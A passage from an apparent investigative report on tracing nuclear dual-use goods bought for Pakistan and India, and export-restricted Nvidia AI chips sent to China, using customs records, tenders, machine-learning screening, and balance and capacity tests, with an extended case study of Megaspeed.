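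About a third of the 33 suppliers were in mainland China, and another third were in Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which are common transshipment points. Hong Kong firms sent only about 1.5 per cent of the shipments to the known and high-risk companies. But 73 per cent of those Hong Kong shipments came from firms that C4ADS had identified as central suppliers, so a few Hong Kong traders apparently specialised in these customers. The Pakistani buyers often ordered pressure transmitters, milling machines, frequency inverters, graphite powder and valves. All of these have uses in both enrichment programmes and ordinary industry, and the descriptions in the shipment records were too vague for C4ADS to tell whether any item was export-controlled.

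One of the 33 was Sunton Tech, a Hong Kong electronics seller that no government had listed. It had supplied at least seven Pakistani companies on the US Entity List. In 2016 and 2017 it sent at least 60 shipments to an alias of one of them, a missile and drone developer listed in 2014. It also sent at least ten shipments to Innovative Equipment, one of the 46, which gave the same address as the Civil Works Organization. According to a German court's 1993 verdict, that organization had bought for Khan's laboratory, so the records led back to the buying network that Dutch and German investigators had pursued decades earlier. But the US listed several of Sunton's customers only between December 2016 and March 2020, so some of the shipments may have predated the restrictions.

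The 46 companies are suspects by association, since a textile mill that needs valves may use the same Hong Kong trader as a centrifuge workshop. C4ADS presented them as a measure of risk and did not claim that they had broken the law. The best support for its selection is that, while the research was under way, the US Commerce Department put on its Entity List at least six companies that C4ADS had rated as especially risky. C4ADS did not publish how many comparable companies outside its selection were listed over the same period, so nobody can calculate how much better than chance its selection was.

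Governments restrict few Indian buyers by name, so Margolin and Bukharin started instead with more than 40,000 public tenders, in which nuclear agencies advertise for goods and services. From these they identified 222 companies that had contracted with seven nuclear facilities outside IAEA inspection. Eighty-six of them had worked for two or more of the facilities. Between January 2017 and July 2019 the 86 companies imported 124,089 shipments, about 93 per cent of them from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Germany accounted for 46 per cent.

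Indian contractors bought openly and directly, while Pakistan's relied more on intermediaries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from some of its restrictions, but not for its uninspected facilities. The United States also restricts far fewer Indian organisations than Pakistani ones. C4ADS treated the Indian purchases as a risk but did not call them illicit.

C4ADS also tried filtering the Indian data by product code. Nearly 10,000 shipments, about 8 per cent of the total, fell under codes that correspond to controlled goods such as maraging steel and carbon fibre. Checking whether the goods were really controlled would have meant reading each entry, which C4ADS did not have time to do.

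Even known suppliers to a bomb-related plant do mostly ordinary business. Seven companies had contracts with the Rare Materials Plant, a centrifuge facility that produces highly enriched uranium. They imported goods worth about $51 million in 31 months, while their purchase orders from the plant came to $1.5 million, about 3 per cent of that. Combining customs data with tenders narrows the search. One Indian company received nine shipments of nuclear-grade graphite gaskets from China in 2018. The shipments alone would mean little, because most modern graphite is of that grade. But tenders show that the company had won 25 orders for gaskets for nuclear facilities, nine of them specifying graphite filling. Nobody has shown that the Chinese gaskets went into those facilities, but the tenders give investigators a reason to check.

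### Machine learning on the same kind of data

Following suppliers by hand took C4ADS a lot of skilled labour, so it spent two years with the Nuclear Threat Initiative testing whether software could do part of the job. Arterburn and colleagues describe two models with different purposes.

The simpler model finds known companies under unfamiliar names. It is a random forest, which builds many decision trees from random portions of the data and combines their votes to classify each new case. The engineers marked shipments by known companies as positive examples and left the rest unlabelled, because some of those might belong to the same companies under another spelling. The model used addresses, cargo and trading partners as well as the importer's name. It flagged about 12,000 shipments that the name search had missed, roughly doubling the total, and saved analysts an estimated 200 hours.

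In one trial on a weekly delivery of 6,179 new shipment records, the random forest flagged 46, and analysts checked them in about an hour. Two were false alarms, and several were real matches that manual screening had overlooked. One ship had carried several of the flagged cargoes, so the analysts checked its other cargoes and circulated their findings within two days of its arrival. The model did poorly at finding companies that were not already listed.

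For that, the team used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then rebuild it. They trained it on all the shipments except those by companies already linked to a weapons programme, so it became good at rebuilding ordinary trade records. They then ran it on every shipment. Shipments that it rebuilt badly were unusual in some way, and the team sent an analyst those that it rebuilt about as badly as the known suspects' shipments. The team drew 50 leads from 4.3 million rows, and the Commerce Department later listed at least four of the companies.

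Unlike the supplier method, the autoencoder could find a company with no recorded link to any known buyer. It picked out a firm that had imported lathes, heat exchangers, valves and measuring instruments and was about half an hour from an enrichment site. Researchers found no trace of the firm online or in company registers, and the US government later acted against two of its foreign suppliers. However, the training data included any illicit buyers not yet identified, so the model may have learned to treat some of their shipments as normal. Shipments can also be unusual for innocent reasons.

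Arterburn and colleagues count at least ten flagged companies that the US government listed during the project, six from the supplier method and four from the autoencoder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's press release, *Machine Learning Boosts Capacity to Expose Illicit Nuclear Trade, New Study Finds*, gives the number as "as many as ten". Ten is a respectable result for researchers without access to secret intelligence, but it is a small part of what they flagged, and a US listing is a government's judgement rather than proof of what the company bought. One graphic in the 2021 study makes the search look more productive than it was by presenting all 3,080 companies in the Pakistani web as new entities of concern in Pakistan. That count included foreign suppliers, and only 46 companies remained after vetting.

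Governments could train better models than outsiders can. Nelson proposes training software on export declarations that include the control-list number of the goods. The software would learn what properly declared shipments of a controlled valve, for example, look like, and then search for similar shipments without the number. Private researchers generally don't have these numbers. They know which companies are suspect and have to infer the rest.

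### Searching for chips by name

The published chip searches have started from the goods and worked towards the companies, because "H100" on a customs form identifies one controlled product, while "valve" could describe many different ones.

In a small early example, *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), the open-source investigators AEOW/INPACT found six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies. In July and October 2024, a Vietnamese electronics firm, Etron Vietnam, sent A100s in lots of 8 and 16 to ELB International in Hong Kong. The investigators identified ELB as a purchasing subsidiary of Suzhou Etron, a manufacturer listed on the Shanghai stock exchange.

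The other route ran through Malaysia. A freight company there flew goods to a firm in Chengdu in February and March 2025, including one consignment labelled "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". No such product exists, because GeForce is Nvidia's line of gaming cards and the H100 is a data-centre chip. AEOW/INPACT suspected that the label was meant to disguise the cargo. It may also have been a clerk's mistake, since anyone trying to hide an H100 would probably leave out its name. The freight company was listed as the supplier, so the investigators could not trace the seller. They could not find the Chengdu firm either. They suggested that the chips might be for a Huawei computing centre, mainly because the firm's address was in the same high-tech zone, which is weak evidence for naming an end user.

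*Covert Compute* (C4ADS, September 2026) used a larger search to identify 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, the search covered A100s, H100s and AD102-series chips, which Nvidia also uses in its most powerful gaming cards of that generation, so not all of the total is data-centre hardware. *Covert Compute* also counts chips bought by Chinese universities, using Chinese government records.

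Two Hong Kong importers dominated the trade. One was ELB International, which AEOW/INPACT had found a year earlier. The other, Profit New, imported $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, shortly before Washington tightened its controls. That day accounts for almost two-thirds of the total, so the study's "consistent pattern" depends heavily on one buyer. Some expensive shipments had suspiciously round values and no entry for weight, freight or insurance. Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, which could plausibly explain why some of the cargo stopped there.

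American rules require a licence to send these chips on to China. Tom's Hardware calls the route technically legal, which may be true under the laws of some countries along the way. C4ADS describes the shipments as diverted, but the records support only the narrower claim that someone exported restricted chips to Hong Kong and China. The sales paperwork would show whether the first buyer had given Nvidia or a server maker a different destination.

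C4ADS says that its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the documents. Prosecutors in an American smuggling case described a sale of 60 H100 baseboards, each holding up to eight chips, for $10.8 million, according to The Wire China. At that price, $13.4 million would buy about 600 H100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled to China through 2025. Even if that estimate is several times too high, nearly all the smuggled chips entered China under other descriptions or outside the records that C4ADS could search.

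Legal trade is also far larger than the trade C4ADS found. Aivres, a Chinese-owned server company in California, sent at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of that was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* reports these figures but notes that they do not establish any illegal transfer to China. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia sells advanced AI chips to US firms owned by Chinese companies* attributes the underlying research to C4ADS. Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud under US investigation, imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Investigators can easily find such companies by searching for the product, but most of the shipments they find will have been lawful at the time.

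### A shipment of "storage chassis"

If the sender leaves out the product name, an investigator has to rely on the customs code and the price. In May 2025, a cargo worth $11 million flew from Malaysia to Shanghai Pudong airport, addressed to Shanghai Kezhan. Bloomberg found the entry in records compiled by the firm Big Trade Data and described it in *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, which appeared in The Straits Times.

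The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis", the housing for a storage server, but the product code was 8471.50, which covers processing units, including computing servers. Dividing the total by the unit price of $264,108 gives about 42 units, allowing for rounding.

Bloomberg judged the price, about a quarter of a million dollars each, too high for a storage chassis but within the range for servers with Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200. Prices in court cases are similar. The 60 baseboards mentioned above cost $180,000 each before anyone had built servers around them. In October 2026 American prosecutors alleged that another smuggler had sent 27 servers worth about $7.6 million to Kuala Lumpur, or about $281,000 each. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that case and a Malaysian seizure of 30 servers, allegedly declared as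 electronic components and valued at about $403,000 each. A clerk's mistake could explain why the Kezhan cargo's description did not fit its code, but probably not why its price matched that of an AI server.

The price is still not enough to identify the chips. A server without AI accelerators can also be very expensive if it has a lot of memory and many drives, and the declared value is only what someone entered on a form. The entry, as Bloomberg described it, has no model or serial number. It also doesn't show that Kezhan kept the machines, since the named receiver may pass the goods on.

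If they were H100 or H200 servers, they were probably not shipped legally, because in May 2025 the US had not yet relaxed its rule on the H200. Kezhan later told a lender that it had servers with H200 chips in Shanghai, but nothing published connects those servers to this flight.

### National totals

Many news reports about smuggling rely on country-level statistics, which are free and easy to read but don't name companies. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) is typical. It reports $6.45 billion in AI chip imports to Malaysia from January to April 2025, citing Taiwanese government data by way of another news site and a post on X. Imports for all of 2024 were $4.88 billion. In March 2025, Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia were almost 15 times as high as a year earlier.

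These figures do not measure chips directly, because Taiwan's trade office published them only for heading 8471, which covers cheap laptops and tablets as well as AI servers. Loose accelerators and other computer parts fall under a separate heading, 8473. AI servers probably drove most of the sudden rise, since few other computers could add billions of dollars in a few months, but the headline number is still an inference.

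The larger problem is that Malaysian data centres had a lawful reason to buy servers, because they could rent them to Chinese customers. Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators have been expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026). A server adds the same amount to Malaysia's imports whether it stays in Johor or leaves for Shenzhen the next week.

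The timing of a surge is equally hard to interpret. Imports rose after American restrictions on China, as one would expect if smugglers had moved their orders to Malaysia, or if Chinese firms that could no longer import chips had begun renting them abroad. Both probably happened, and the totals do not show how much of the rise each caused.

Sales figures by country can also mislead because, as TrendForce notes, Nvidia reported its revenue by billing location, which need not be where the goods went. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* says that Nvidia booked $104 billion through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, far more than the island's data centres would suggest. In late November 2026, server makers including Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders through. If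 the halt lasts, import totals for those countries should fall sharply, whether or not smuggling does.

A surge mainly gives investigators a reason to look for the individual companies behind it. If one importer accounts for much of the increase, they can ask where its machines are.

### Choosing the seed

Nuclear and chip investigators can use the same databases, name cleaning, supplier searches and price checks, but they start from different seeds, the items they search for first. For Pakistan, the seed was a list of known end users and their buyers that governments had spent decades compiling. The list stayed useful because a weapons programme has few facilities and buys for them year after year. For India, the tenders served the same purpose. Investigators could not have started with the goods themselves, because so many factories import valves and pressure gauges.

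Chip investigators have no comparable list. Any company with money and a warehouse can resell servers, the final customer may be one of many Chinese firms that use AI, and a reseller can close after a few orders. But the product is distinctive because only a few models matter, each has a well-known name, and an eight-chip server is so expensive that its price can identify it when the name is missing.

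A product search also yields company names, which investigators can then trace as they do in nuclear cases, by moving from one suspect to its suppliers' other customers. AEOW/INPACT started to do this when it looked for the source of the A100s in Malaysia and found an Indian exporter, Beehive Tech Solutions, that had sold some to Malaysian firms in 2024. This step is riskier for chips, though, because an ordinary distributor may serve hundreds of legitimate buyers. A Hong Kong trader that sells mainly to listed Pakistani companies has far fewer innocent customers who could be mistaken for suspects.

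## Imports set against installed machines: the Megaspeed case

Trade records can show that a company imported a large number of AI chips, but not that it still has them. To check, investigators can use a calculation called here the balance test. They take the number of chips the company received, then subtract those found on its premises and those it lawfully sold or sent on. If none are left over, the company probably hasn't diverted any. If some are, their whereabouts need explaining, but a remainder alone doesn't show diversion.

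The import figure comes from customs data. Outsiders rarely have access to the buildings where the machines are installed, so they depend on landlords, officials or the manufacturer for a count. Lawful resales are the hardest to count, because a sale within one country leaves no customs entry. Any mistake in these figures changes the remainder by the same amount. For an importer of 100,000 chips, a 5 per cent error would be 5,000 chips, more than the number involved in each of eight of the twelve cases of alleged diversion that Epoch AI lists.

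Journalists have come closest to a full balance for Megaspeed International, the Singapore neocloud that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware.

### What Megaspeed imported

Megaspeed began in 2023, when the Chinese gaming company 7Road split off its Singapore business. C4ADS (2026) counts it among companies with opaque ownership. In early 2024, Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. For *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), New York Times reporters searched the trade database ImportGenius for Speedmatrix and found more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, worth nearly $2 billion. Most came from Aivres, a Chinese-owned server company in California.

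An entry dated 27 June 2024 records a $25.4 million air shipment from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and names both the server model and the chip, Nvidia's H800. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, had no obvious reason to hide the name. Nvidia had concluded that Megaspeed was a Singaporean company, and on that basis Speedmatrix could buy the servers without a licence. If Megaspeed had still been a Chinese subsidiary, the purchases would have broken American law. Because Speedmatrix described its goods openly, reporters could count them far more easily than a cargo labelled "storage chassis".

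They also visited Speedmatrix's addresses. The registered address was a dilapidated shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign. The working office was on the upper floors of a shopping mall in Johor, where an administrator coming out for lunch, when asked what the company did, replied, "It's not clear." This is weak evidence about the chips, because a company that rents out servers in other firms' data centres needs few office staff.

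An earlier inspection gave more cause for concern. In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre at Sedenak Tech Park in Johor. Three people familiar with the visit told The New York Times that Nvidia hardware there was still in boxes. Some companies pass such checks by showing inspectors the goods, then shipping them elsewhere. But Megaspeed had bought about a billion dollars' worth of equipment in the three months after its first deliveries, and a new company could well have fallen behind on unpacking it. American officials suspected that some chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

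The newspaper had an intake figure but no count of installed machines, so it could not do the subtraction.

### Fifty thousand chips

Bloomberg published the import and inspection figures in December 2025. *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), the Thai newspaper Thairath's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs) between its founding and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. More than half were Blackwell chips. Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's sites and catalogued "servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs", according to a passage quoted by Epoch AI.

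| Item | Chips | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Imported, 2023 to November 2025 | at least 136,000 | Malaysian and Indonesian customs records |
| Found at the sites | about 86,000 | Nvidia's inspections |
| Lawfully resold or sent on | unknown | no public record |
| Remainder | about 50,000 | subtraction |

The remainder is about 37 per cent of the imports, worth $1.7 billion at the average import value of $34,000 a chip. Bloomberg's import total is more than twice that of *The New York Times*, partly because it includes Indonesia and covers five more months. An investigator who searched only one country's records under one subsidiary's name would have found far fewer chips, and might have found no remainder.

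In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. A year later, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg found that Nvidia had given American officials a count of the chips Megaspeed bought through Nvidia's hardware partners that was 50,000 chips too low. This undercount may explain the disagreement.

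If Nvidia compared its inspections with a sales total that was also 50,000 too low, the two would have matched, while Bloomberg's comparison with customs data left a gap. This is an inference from two similar round numbers, and nobody has published the count itself. It is plausible because Nvidia may not know who buys from its distributors and server makers. In that case, customs data can be a better record of what a customer received than the manufacturer's own sales data.

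### What else could explain the gap

The missing chips may have been in storage. Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had checked additional warehouses and that they held the missing hardware. It didn't say how many chips it found there, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the warehouses held all of the missing chips.

Some chips may have arrived too late to be counted. Malaysian records show at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a late Blackwell model, entering for Megaspeed in November 2025. Bloomberg's total ran through that month. If it included these chips and Nvidia's inspectors had done most of their counting earlier, this delivery would explain about a third of the missing chips. Epoch AI thinks the missing chips were mostly Blackwells. As the newest chips, Blackwells would be the most likely to still be in transit or in crates, but they were also the chips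 that Chinese black-market buyers wanted most. Knowing the model therefore doesn't help much in deciding between late installation and smuggling.

Inspectors may also have missed some sites, because Megaspeed used several data centres in at least two countries and Nvidia could count only what it visited. But the inspection figure may also be too high. Stanciuc recounts that Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Perhaps another tenant had leased the space and sublet it to Megaspeed, so the operators didn't know the name. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg, and without an explanation the 86,000 figure is less reliable than it looks.

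Megaspeed could have sold machines to another company in Malaysia. Before November 2026, such a sale was generally lawful if the buyer had no Chinese parent, and it would not have appeared in customs data. Nobody has published evidence of a sale on this scale. Megaspeed could settle whether it sold the machines by producing invoices, and whether they are in storage by producing a list of serial numbers.

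Finally, the import figure may count some chips twice. A server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia would appear as an import in both countries. A replacement for a faulty board would also appear as a new import, even though the number of working chips had not changed. Double counting could plausibly account for a few thousand chips, but an error of 50,000 would mean more than a third of recorded imports were repeats.

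Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the company's machines are too big to smuggle, telling reporters in Taipei in 2025 that a Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, one of them an Nvidia employee, with smuggling 74 Blackwell servers into China by sea, air and lorry. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a *New York Times* investigation carried by The Business Times, reports that one defendant had texted a request for a driver with a forklift. If each server held eight chips, the cargo came to about 600, or just over 1 per cent of Megaspeed's remainder of 50,000. The case is strong evidence that such machines can be smuggled, but it doesn't show that anyone smuggled 50,000 chips.

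Epoch AI handles the uncertainty sensibly. Its table of allegations lists the 50,000 chips under diversion, where they make up about 111,000 of the table's 282,000 H100 equivalents. In its model, however, the number Megaspeed diverted can be as low as zero, while the minimum for a case with a US indictment is half the alleged amount. Quoting the table's total without the model would treat an unexplained gap as established smuggling.

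### Does the buyer have room for its order?

The capacity test checks whether a buyer has the space and electricity to run what it has ordered. It requires no inventory, and a seller can apply it before shipping anything.

Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at a maximum of about 10 kilowatts, or roughly 1.3 kilowatts a chip. At that rate, Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would need about 170 megawatts at full load, before cooling. More than half of them were Blackwells, which draw more. The 50,000 missing chips would need over 60 megawatts. Data-centre operators often publish their capacity in megawatts, and a tenant using that much power is hard to overlook. Bloomberg found a gap between Megaspeed's declared data-centre capacity and its imports, according to Tom's Hardware.

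That gap supports the result of the balance test, but less strongly than it may seem, because both comparisons use the same import total. If double counting had inflated the customs figure, Megaspeed would appear to have too little space as well as too few machines. One would also expect a young company to be short of space if its servers arrived before its buildings were finished.

American prosecutors have used the same reasoning. They allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which sent many of them on to China. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, the company "did not have the capacity to store or use" that many. The prosecutors also allege that brokers working with the defendants arranged the onward shipments, so their case does not depend on the capacity argument alone. Epoch AI thinks the front company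 is not Megaspeed.

Nvidia told outsiders that it used the capacity test itself. In spring 2025 four of its executives briefed Gregory Allen, then a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Allen, who took notes, told *The New York Times* that the executives listed checks on a customer's electricity supply, place of incorporation, financial backers and any Chinese ownership. He said they insisted that smugglers could not get past these checks.

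The capacity test can't support a claim like that. It can expose a buyer who orders a thousand servers but has only a mailing address, but a buyer who rents a suitable hall will pass, even after sending the servers elsewhere. Smugglers have also passed in-person inspections. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, and Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

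Investigators can also compare a company's imports with its cash. Megaspeed held $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, according to Thairath, and then imported hardware worth about 800 times as much. It has not explained how it paid. Neoclouds commonly borrow against contracts with large customers, so a small bank balance doesn't prove that a hidden buyer was paying, but it gives investigators a reason to ask who the customers were. One was Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, which rented chips from Megaspeed outside China.

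### The official inquiry and a secret block

The US government was already investigating when the newspapers published. The Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026 that Commerce had opened its inquiry in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025, a year after the imports began, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, which would help show how many chips the company had received. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an in-person check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement calls its chief executive.

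That same month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, but the public learned of this only in November 2026. When *The New York Times* noticed in 2025 that the shipments had stopped by late July, Nvidia confirmed, without giving a reason, that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months. In November 2025 Nvidia also told Bloomberg that it had checked with American officials, who answered that it did not have to stop supplying Megaspeed. These statements gave little indication that a block was in force.

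The Justice Department took over the criminal investigation after the June check. In late 2025 it asked BIS to pause its own work, and BIS has made no progress since, according to the Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had called the head of BIS about the case and contacted its investigators, who declined to meet him. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* notes that the sequence of events doesn't show that his approach caused the transfer, or that Nvidia got favourable treatment. The Justice Department often joins BIS when an export case turns criminal, but officials considered the timing and the pause unusual.

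### Deliveries after the block

Trade records showed that Megaspeed's imports had started again. The 17,544 GB300 chips that reached Malaysia in November 2025 were worth about $787 million. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*, *The New York Times* found that more than $800 million worth of Nvidia hardware went to Speedmatrix between October 2025 and February 2026, most of it listed as containing Blackwell chips. The two newspapers probably counted many of the same deliveries, so adding their figures would be a mistake.

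Nvidia says that it stopped all sales and shipments in June 2025, that the block is still in place, and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. That could account for some entries, but it is hard to reconcile with 17,544 chips at about $45,000 each, equal to 13 per cent of everything Bloomberg had counted up to then. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* notes that the hardware may have reached Speedmatrix through third parties rather than directly from Nvidia. In that case Nvidia could have kept to its block while its partners did not. *The New York Times* showed Nvidia some of the shipping records in November 2026 but got no explanation of why the deliveries continued.

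Nobody has published a new count of installed machines to compare with these later imports. At least some Blackwells appear to have been running in Malaysia. The newspaper reported, citing one person familiar with the visit, that Jensen Huang and Alibaba executives went to a data centre there late in 2025 where Megaspeed's engineers were working with the chips. Renting those machines to Alibaba would not be diversion, even if it made Washington uncomfortable. Bloomberg has also reported Nvidia hardware at a Shanghai site tied to Alice Huang, but a machine found there would account for part of the gap only if someone could match it to one of Megaspeed's imports.

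### On the Entity List, without charges

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that Commerce had not added anyone to the list since October 2025. Commerce acted two weeks after Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang. The admission brought Megaspeed far more attention than the missing chips had. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, publicly demanded to know why the listing had taken so long.

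Suppliers now need a licence to send Megaspeed anything covered by American export rules, and officials will presume that they should refuse it. The stated reason is the "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) emphasises that the rule doesn't state that any diversion took place. Some newspapers went further than the rule, reporting that the government had accused Megaspeed of compromising national security. Anyone who cites the listing as proof that the 50,000 chips went to China is claiming more than the officials did.

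The criminal inquiry has also produced no public accusation. The joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed, and The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the statement named neither the rules investigators thought the company might have broken nor the goods involved. As of early December 2026 the government hasn't shown any evidence, though it may be keeping some for a trial.

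Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls and the laws of every country where it works. After Bloomberg's 2025 article, it complained that the report could cause misunderstandings. In November 2026 it said that inspections by the American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia had found no evidence of violations, that Alice Huang had left in August 2025, and that it was considering legal action over misleading reporting. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The inspections count in Megaspeed's favour, but Nvidia has not published what it found in the extra warehouses, and two of the landlords contradicted Nvidia's list of visits.

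### The heavy-water balance

Nuclear investigators faced a similar problem in the 1980s with heavy water, in which most of the hydrogen is deuterium, a heavier form. Some reactors use heavy water to slow neutrons, which lets them run on natural uranium. These reactors also produce plutonium, which can be used in a bomb instead of enriched uranium. India's Madras I is one of them. It needs a full charge of heavy water to start and loses only a little each year, so anyone who knows the design can estimate how much its operator must have obtained.

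Gary Milhollin, the American law professor who founded the Wisconsin Project, traced heavy water that Norway had exported. Some of the decade's illicit trade ran through Alfred Hempel, a West German dealer. Drawing on the International Institute for Strategic Studies' dossier, Hajira Asaf Khan writes in *Illicit Trade in Nuclear Black Market and Present-Day Challenges* that Hempel supplied India with large consignments of heavy water, some of them bought in China. He sent them through many countries to hide the customer. The water let India run Madras I without the international inspections that buying openly would have brought.

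The Madras and Megaspeed calculations work in opposite directions. At Madras, the investigator starts with a running reactor and asks where its heavy water came from. If declared imports and the output of India's own plants fall short of a full charge, the rest must have come from an undeclared supplier, unless the plants produced more than outsiders believed. With Megaspeed, the investigator starts with the imports and asks where the chips went. Chips that nobody has found may be in a warehouse, on a ship, in another company's data hall or in Shenzhen, and the shortfall is the same in each case. The Madras shortfall is much stronger evidence because the reactor could not run without the missing heavy water.

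Sale records also gave the heavy-water investigators a firmer starting point. Few countries made heavy water for export, and they sold it by the tonne to a handful of customers. Almost nobody outside the nuclear industry needed that much, so Milhollin could work from individual sales. This is much harder with ordinary dual-use goods, such as those imported by the Indian contractors that C4ADS studied, because nobody could tell which of the imports went to nuclear plants. Chips fall between the two. Investigators can identify the models by name, but Nvidia's partners sell them to thousands of lawful customers, and Megaspeed's hardware had passed through at least one other company before it reached Malaysia.

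States that bought heavy water from Norway also pledged to the Norwegian government that they would use it peacefully, so years later Norwegian officials, journalists or members of parliament could ask them to show where it was. No government made such a pledge about Megaspeed's servers. Because Megaspeed passed as a Singaporean company, nobody had to file a licence application naming the final user, and any undertaking was private, between Megaspeed and its suppliers.

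Pledges gave little protection against a dealer like Hempel, who could name one country on the papers and deliver the heavy water to another. The pledge then came from a government that didn't receive the shipment, or no government made one. An investigator could still find the shipment in the exporter's records and ask the named buyer whether it had arrived, but by then the heavy water would already be in the reactor.

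For chips, the count of installed machines may become easier to obtain. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would begin requiring buyers outside the United States to use software that identifies the location of their AI servers. Nvidia would then have a running count of each customer's machines, but outsiders could compare it with customs records only if Nvidia, or a government that obtained the data, published it.

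## Shell companies and ownership: who stands behind the buyer

A customs record names the company that received the goods, but it may not show who controls that company. Ownership can decide whether a sale is legal. Megaspeed, for example, could buy restricted servers for Malaysia without a licence only because Nvidia had concluded it was Singaporean. Investigators of both chips and nuclear goods therefore look for the beneficial owner, the person or body that ultimately owns or controls a company.

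### Four kinds of company behind one register entry

Most countries keep a public register of companies, which usually lists each company's founding date, address, directors and line of business, and in some countries its shareholders. An entry might, for example, be for a six-month-old Singapore company with one local director, a secretary who serves dozens of other firms, an address in a shared office block and "wholesale of computer equipment" as its business.

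A Singapore company that lists one director and a rented address might be a shell company that only holds shares or a bank account, which is legal and common. It might instead be a front company, whose director takes orders from a hidden buyer. An honest reseller could file the same details, since one person can run a small trading business from a rented address. So could the subsidiary of a foreign group, because Singapore law requires a locally resident director and these subsidiaries often hire one from the firm that does their paperwork.

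Investigators have to look beyond the entry to tell these apart. They search for other companies with the same directors, secretary or address, and compare the company's founding date with its first large orders in trade data. They also check whether it has changed its name or declared business. If they suspect a corporate parent, they read the parent's accounts, because listed companies normally disclose their main subsidiaries. Finally, they visit the company's address.

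### Replacements for blacklisted traders

On 16 March 2020 the US Commerce Department put three trading companies on its Entity List for contributing to nuclear work in Pakistan that the IAEA does not inspect. Kepler Corporation and NESTACC were in Islamabad, and Pegasus General Trading was in Sharjah, United Arab Emirates. *Hot Commodities* (Margolin and Bukharin, 2020), published the same day, describes how C4ADS had identified all three from public records over the previous months.

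Kepler drew attention because 70 per cent of its suppliers had also shipped to companies known to have bought for Pakistan's nuclear or missile programmes. In January 2019 it imported six valves labelled "nuclear safety class 2", at about $2,646 each, from a Hong Kong firm whose only other Pakistani customers were a nuclear power station and a suspected front for the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. C4ADS couldn't tell whether the valves were subject to export controls. It also found that two companies on American or Japanese lists had used Kepler's address. They may only have been earlier tenants, so the shared address is useful evidence mainly because the suppliers overlap as well.

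Pegasus had sent NESTACC more than 90 shipments since 2016, including pressure gauges, frequency inverters and graphite. NESTACC had also registered Pegasus's web address, which a customer does not normally do for its supplier. But the corporate register dated Pegasus to June 2018, two years after the first of those shipments, so an investigator who relied on it would have thought the firm younger than it was. Pegasus may have re-registered in a new legal form.

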